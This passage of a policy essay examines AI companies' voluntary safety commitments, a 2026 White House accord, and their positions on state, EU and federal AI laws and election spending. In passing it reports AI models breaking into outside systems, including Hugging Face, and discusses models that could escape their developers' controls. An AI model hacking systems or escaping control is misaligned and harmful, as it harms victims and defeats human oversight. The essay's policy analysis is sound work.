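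The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check. By March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR had counted 12 frameworks from the 20 companies that had signed. Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all had one, so most of the companies without one were further from the frontier.

### Late and missing safety reports

In 2023 Google promised to publish reports on significant new public releases, including the results of safety tests. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to paying users, and within days it opened the model to everyone. Google published its first report on the model about three weeks after the launch, and outside experts complained that the report contained little detail.

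Google replied that the March version was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that fuller documentation would come with the general release. The 2023 commitments set no deadline for a report, so a late report did not clearly break them. But people were already using the experimental version and could not see the test results. In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, accusing Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them, but also told Time that the UK's AISI had received the model only after its release.

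xAI was later still. It published a draft framework for the Paris summit and said a revised version would follow within three months, but it did not produce one until August 2025. In July it had released Grok 4 without a safety report. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised this publicly, and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, answered that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Outsiders couldn't examine the results until xAI published a short report about six weeks after the launch. xAI hadn't signed the 2023 commitments, so its only joint promise was the Seoul one, which required companies to be open about how they applied their frameworks but did not specify a report for each model.

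OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, explaining that it wasn't a frontier model. That description was reasonable, since OpenAI was already selling stronger models. The case also shows that the effect of a company's promise depends heavily on who applies its definitions. Google decided what counted as experimental, and OpenAI decided what counted as frontier and what counted towards its 20 percent pledge.

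Writing up tests a company has already run costs very little compared with building the model. The delays therefore suggest that Google and xAI either hadn't finished the work or cared more about the launch date. This fits the critics' second prediction, that companies under competition cut safety work that takes time. Public criticism may have hurried both companies, but it came after the launch, when the reports could no longer affect the decision to release.

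### Clauses about what rivals do

Some safety frameworks allow a company to lower its standards if a competitor does. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, and it must say publicly what it is doing, judge that relaxing its safeguards doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, whether the company adopted some measures depended partly on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic's 2024 policy reserved a similar right to lower its safeguards, and in 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause even if its competitors didn't.

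The reasoning behind these clauses works fairly well for misuse. If a competitor's chatbot already explains how to make a poison, refusing the same question in ChatGPT prevents little harm. The reasoning works badly for models that act against their developers' wishes, because each company that relaxes its controls adds another system that might escape.

The clauses also let standards fall in steps. Suppose OpenAI's filters block 99 percent of dangerous requests and a careless rival's block 80 percent. If OpenAI judged that the overall risk had hardly changed, it could drop to 85 percent, because its filters would still be more protective than the rival's. A third company with a similar clause could then point to two competitors instead of one to justify lowering its own standards.

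Game theory offers a partial defence of clauses that let a company lower its safeguards if a rival does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of a long race, two firms can sustain restraint if each would respond to the other's cheating, and rivals can learn from a published clause what response to expect. But the threat only deters a rival that would lose if it were carried out. A company that is behind and has weak safeguards may not mind if the leaders lower theirs, and may even welcome it.

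### Agreeing on safety without forming a cartel

If each company's caution depends on its rivals, the obvious solution is for them to agree on a common standard. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum for this kind of cooperation in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes two of its main activities: a fund for independent safety research and a voluntary arrangement for sharing information. The forum has published very little about how that arrangement works. The forum also doesn't grade its members the way INPO grades nuclear plants, and Felstead's list of members doesn't include xAI or Nvidia.

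Felstead suggests that companies cooperate more closely, for example by reporting accidents and near misses to one another, sharing computing power for safety work, agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold, and testing one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025.

The last of these is the hardest to reconcile with antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree on restricting what they sell. An agreement to delay new models would look like such a restriction, whatever its purpose. Exchanging details of unreleased models could also reveal commercial plans. American courts have not been receptive to the defence that competition is dangerous. In 1978 an engineers' association argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court still struck down its ban on competitive bidding.

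Until 2024, American regulators had joint guidelines that recognised the benefits of some collaboration between competitors. That year, Anthropic asked the government to clarify which kinds of safety cooperation were legal. Felstead argues that legal uncertainty can deter companies from cooperating even if their fears are unfounded, and proposes new guidance and legislation based on existing rules for joint research and information sharing.

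A pause agreed among the leading companies might make the world safer, but it could also benefit their owners by keeping prices high and protecting the companies' lead. The suspicion behind antitrust law is therefore reasonable here, and it is a reason to have a government approve and supervise such agreements, as it can with other exceptions to competition law.

Antitrust risk is a serious obstacle to a shared speed limit of the kind Gan modelled, but not to most of what the companies promised in 2023 and 2024. Google and xAI, for example, didn't need a competitor's consent to publish their own safety reports on time.

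### The accord of September 2026

Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, first reported that Mark Zuckerberg had the idea for the newest agreement. Stan (2026), in *'This is a start'*, adds that the idea came out of a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, helped gather support. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to it, but their companies didn't sign. Both companies had signed the earlier agreements in 2023 and in Seoul.

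Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, links the accord's wording on hacking to the summer's break-ins. The companies' text, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives almost in full, has four layers:

1. Each company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, during training and after release. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biological threats and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking other systems "in unintended ways".
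2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The third layer is weaker than it appears, because the company decides how its safeguards are intended to work. Suppose a company designs a filter to catch 60 percent of requests for help with chemical weapons, and it does. An auditor could truthfully report that the filter was operating as intended, even if a better one would have caught 95 percent. The outside certifiers of Responsible Care had much the same problem.

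The published text also doesn't require a company to show the auditor's findings to the public or the government. The findings go to the board committee, whose independence is doubtful at Meta and SpaceX because one man controls the shareholder vote at each company. OpenAI and Anthropic already have safety committees, so the fourth layer may change little for them.

Employees can notice a danger and still be unable to make their company act on it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

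### What has happened since

The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when officials from the administration's AI task force met the six signatories. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House announced that by 31 December the companies would form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a process for introducing the controls. The companies also promised to have "minimum internal standards" in place by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

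These dates let outsiders see when a company misses a step, which the 2023 commitments did not. But hiring an auditor is much easier than passing an audit. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies also have to hire the auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor could start work with no agreed standard to apply. As of 6 December, none of the deadlines had passed.

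### Is a weak agreement better than none?

Zuckerberg defended the accord as "a start" that the whole industry could accept. This argument is stronger than it sounds, because a demanding text might have lost companies that publish little about safety, such as Meta and xAI. A modest standard could do more good than a strict one that binds only careful companies, provided it really binds the careless ones too. Gan doesn't expect this accord to slow the race, though.

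Another reason Trump gave for leaving the work to the companies was that their models are very complex and hard for outsiders to get into. The companies do know the most about their models, but AISI and METR have both found problems that Anthropic's own checks or reports missed. Huang argued that safety and innovation don't conflict because companies earn trust by being safe. That is true of faults that customers notice, but by the companies' own accounts, the summer's break-ins involved faults in models under test, and the victims were often not their customers.

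Supporters can also say that the alternative was nothing. Duball describes the accord in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* as a stopgap while Congress is deadlocked and Trump opposes federal legislation. The companies wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Eric Barbry, a French lawyer quoted in New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), said that voluntary codes like this one can't simply be ignored, especially when calls for regulation are growing.

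Barbry nevertheless asked who would punish a company that failed to comply, and said that an audit, the strongest tool in the text, wouldn't stop incidents like those of the summer. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing the harm would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself. Even some of those who signed were lukewarm. Dario Amodei also called the accord a start, and Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". The accord is weaker than Musk's description suggests, because each company hires its own examiner instead of being graded by another company.

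Eight days earlier, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, had signed a declaration calling for mandatory testing and independent reviews of the most advanced models. The United States, Britain, China, Russia and France did not sign. American voters also seem unconvinced by self-regulation. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September poll in which 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development.

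A voluntary accord could weaken that pressure without removing its cause, as Responsible Care may have done for chemical companies. The critics' fourth prediction, that companies prefer promises to binding rules, fits the origin of this pledge well, because the head of a frontier developer drafted it without penalties while demands for regulation were rising. The pledge is only weak evidence about the other companies that signed it, since a company that wanted a law might still have signed while waiting for one.

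### Inspectors, penalties and a regulator in reserve

Unlike INPO's scheme, the 2023 and Seoul promises had no inspectors, penalties or regulator behind them. The accord may provide inspection if the auditors get full access to the models and records and the companies later agree on a meaningful standard. But each auditor will report to the company that pays for the audit, and may want the contract renewed.

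The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no penalties of its own, but breaking a promise could still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include a company that advertised an audit that never took place. Investors could sue a listed company that misled them about its compliance. Both kinds of case require a fairly clear falsehood, and a promise to have "robust" controls is so vague that it would be hard to show a company had broken it. Victims can also sue over the harm itself. Duball reports that OpenAI already faces a class action over its models' break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

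It is hard to say which regulator would step in if the companies failed to make AI safe. When Trump listed agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he mentioned the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. The task force can call meetings and publish dates, but the December statement gave it no power to stop a release. Trump said in September that he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but he did not say what powers it would have.

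The administration's closeness to the industry makes the threat of regulation less believable. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for the company, and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee. This doesn't show that the money affected the policy, since Trump had his own reasons for wanting fast AI development. Even INPO needed the NRC's help at Peach Bottom. Under the accord, an auditor who reports in 2027 that a company's controls don't work has nobody else to tell if the board does nothing.

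## What companies do when a safety law would bind them

Lawmakers in California, New York, Brussels and Washington have written rules that, unlike the White House accord, carry penalties. The critics' fourth prediction is that companies prefer promises to binding rules. Nearly every frontier developer says it favours regulation in general, so a better test of the prediction is what each company said about a particular bill while the bill could still fail.

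### California's two bills

The California legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, be able to shut the model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar damage. If a violation led to serious harm, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or $100 million for a model that took $1 billion of computing.

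OpenAI wrote to the bill's author that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that such rules should come from the federal government. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic offered its support only if legislators made changes, including removing penalties that applied before any harm occurred. Legislators made many of the changes, and Dario Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain. Elon Musk said California should probably pass it. Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress had also opposed the bill, so a company could have had reasons other than self-interest to oppose it.

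A year later Newsom signed SB 53. Large developers must now publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, tell the state about serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The law dropped SB 1047's audits, shutdown requirement and ban on releasing dangerous models. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says state bills shifted from liability to transparency partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

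Anthropic endorsed SB 53 days before the legislature passed it. OpenAI had urged Newsom to let companies comply with federal or European rules instead, but it welcomed the law after he signed it. Meta called it a step in the right direction. OpenAI and Meta had opposed the previous bill, and their shift reflected changes in the legislation more than changes in the companies. Several of SB 53's main requirements resembled things they had already promised to do voluntarily.

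### New York and Europe

New York's RAISE Act took a similar course. The version legislators passed in June 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained that its definitions were too broad and that the fines could hurt smaller companies. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the amended version.

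In July 2025 the European Union published a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. Signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which was already law. A company that refuses must still obey the Act, which allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, or about $6 billion for Meta. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

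The table draws on the companies' letters, their executives' public statements and the European Commission's list of signatories. A dash means the company took no clear public position.

| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code | Federal audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked for alternatives, then welcomed it | Supported the final version | Signed | Supports a requirement |
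| Anthropic | Gave qualified approval after changes | Endorsed | Criticised the first version, supported the final one | Signed | Drafted its own bill |
| Google | Opposed | – | – | Signed, with reservations | – |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a step in the right direction | – | Refused | – |
| xAI | Musk supported it | – | – | Signed one chapter of three | – |

### Money in the 2026 elections

Companies and investors can also try to influence who writes the laws. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, traces the AI industry's method to a cryptocurrency group, which built a huge fund to punish politicians who wanted rules it opposed and reward friendly ones in both parties. The money goes through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

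*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are among its other biggest donors. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, has significant backing from Anthropic. Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that none of it be spent on elections.

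| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1m against Alex Bores | About $15m for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8m for Darline Graham | – | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary | – | Buckhout lost in November |
| Alabama 2nd District | – | $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost in November |
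| Colorado 8th District | – | $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | – | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in the primary | Ricketts won |

The figures in the first two rows come from Stan, and the rest come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. White gives a lower figure for South Carolina, nearly $4.1 million.

Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, so his race was the clearest test of whether money could be used to punish a legislator for regulating AI. By Sledge's count, 42 percent of what the two networks spent in the primaries went to this race. Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Public First lost despite outspending Leading the Future by nearly two to one.

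Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, where victories are weak evidence of its influence. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The spending could still work by frightening legislators who noticed what happened to Bores, but members of Congress put forward their strongest AI bills within weeks of the election, so it didn't frighten all of them.

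### The federal bills

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main ones, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Anthropic had circulated its own draft in October.

| Proposal | Who examines the models | How the government could stop a release | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
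| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent organisations | It could block dangerous models, but would set no binding safety standards | Stay in force |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers would need approval first | Stay in force |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block them | Stay in force |
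| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court | Lose their force if they specifically govern frontier AI |

The last column matters because a weak national law that overrides state laws can leave companies with fewer obligations than before. Supporters of a single national standard want to spare developers from having to follow 50 different sets of state rules. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft that preceded FRONTIER the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good unless its override of state laws were narrowed.

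OpenAI backed part of the FRONTIER bill in September. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time the company had supported a federal requirement for outside audits. The version then before Congress would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, so supporting it would show more commitment from OpenAI.

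Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, which Politico obtained and published, angered many of the company's usual allies. If an evaluator discovered that a new model could escape its developer's controls, the MONITOR Act would keep the model off the market until it had approval. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic's draft would let the government block the model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage.

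The Commerce Department would have to prove this to a judge, who would not have to defer to the department or the evaluator. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft doesn't require the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model on sale. Developers could also choose and pay their evaluators, and Bullock predicted that auditors would compete to be the cheapest and least bothersome.

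Anthropic had a reasonable case for involving a judge. Its dispute with the Pentagon suggested that an official who could block any model at will might use that power for revenge. But a court could review an emergency order after officials issued it, which would protect the company without leaving a dangerous model on the market in the meantime. Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

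### Counting methods of influence

Bills and campaign donations leave public records, but much lobbying happens in private. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, tried to catalogue the whole range of methods by which companies can capture regulators as well as research fields. They identified 27 mechanisms in five categories:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political donations
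- conflicting roles, such as officials who leave government to work for a company they regulated
- pressure on other businesses, such as recruiting small firms to oppose a rule
- evasion of the law
- influence over research and public debate

They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection that researchers had built, and took the other 75 from Reuters' coverage of AI policy around three international summits between October 2023 and March 2025. They found 249 instances across 89 of the articles. The most common argument accompanying them was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles.

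The list of mechanisms is more useful than the counts of how often each one appeared. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the researchers' collection but only 3 percent of those from Reuters, so the counts depend heavily on the choice of articles. Two people labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, and they settled their differences by discussion.

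The categories are also broad. A company that breaks copyright law or exaggerates what its product can do counts as contributing to capture, even if no regulator changes course. Lobbying counts whichever way a company pushes, so Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 would qualify along with OpenAI's letter against SB 1047. Birhane and colleagues say their study is descriptive and doesn't measure how far capture has gone or what causes it.

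### Do safety rules protect the biggest companies?

Some sceptics of regulation suspect the opposite, that large developers welcome safety laws because small rivals can't afford to comply. If compliance cost every developer $10 million a year, it would take 10 percent of the revenue of a start-up with $100 million in sales, but only about 0.015 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace. A large company might gladly pay that to keep the start-up out of its market.

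*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulation drifts towards the wishes of concentrated industries, which have more money and more reason to lobby than the scattered public does. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a related case against a central AI regulator, and notes that industries can capture a regulator without corruption. It adds that AI companies might capture such an agency, but so might lawyers, doctors and media companies, who could use it to protect themselves from competition by AI.

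OpenAI's history partly supports the suspicion. In 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to require licences for powerful models, which could have made it harder for new companies to catch up. But he proposed licences only for models above a certain capability level, so most start-ups would not have needed one.

The laws give little support to the suspicion that the largest companies want them as a barrier to entry. SB 1047 exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train, and SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, so the start-up in the example would escape most of the cost. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the first federal draft would have reached smaller firms, but only those with revenue above $50 million. Three of the largest companies also opposed SB 1047, which is odd if they wanted such laws to keep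 out competitors. Clark, at Anthropic, cited the danger to small companies as a reason to change the RAISE Act.

Rules can still favour one large company over another. Meta has released many models for anyone to download, and it can't recall copies that people have already saved. A duty to prevent misuse would therefore be harder for Meta to meet than for a company that runs its models on its own computers. Anthropic and OpenAI might welcome such a rule partly for this reason, though it would also address a real danger.

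### What the companies would accept

The record fits the critics' prediction better than it fits the theory about small rivals. Companies mostly opposed rules that could stop a release or make them pay heavily for harm, and came to accept rules that made them publish what they were doing. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while the bill could still have failed, but the law's penalties are small and it required little that the company hadn't already promised. Anthropic's approval of SB 1047 is stronger evidence against the prediction, although it was hedged and came only after legislators had weakened the bill. OpenAI's support for federal audits is also some evidence against it, but two weeks later the company promised to hire an auditor anyway.

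The European code is harder to classify. The companies that signed it accepted detailed obligations backed by large fines, but the Act would have applied to them whether they signed or not. Meta refused to sign, but it was rejecting one way of complying with the Act rather than the Act itself.

The split among companies undermines the idea that AI's owners share a political programme. Andreessen and Horowitz put $50 million into fighting the kind of law that Amodei paid to promote. Founders control both Google and Meta, yet Google signed the code and Meta refused. Business interests can explain part of this, since Anthropic markets itself to cautious customers as careful and a venture capital firm profits from many start-ups. But if each company's position depends on its own interests, then owners do not want the same thing simply because they are owners.

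A narrower claim still holds, which is that when a specific bill would have let officials stop a company's own models, the company usually opposed it or tried to limit that power. Anthropic did so in October even while asking for a federal law. The SAFE AI Act should be a harder test, because it would let the government limit how fast developers increase their models' capabilities. Anthropic has said it wants a coordinated slowdown, and all the labs in Gan's model would gain from one. If Anthropic or any other leading developer backed that part of the bill while the bill's passage was still in doubt, that would be the best evidence so far against the prediction.
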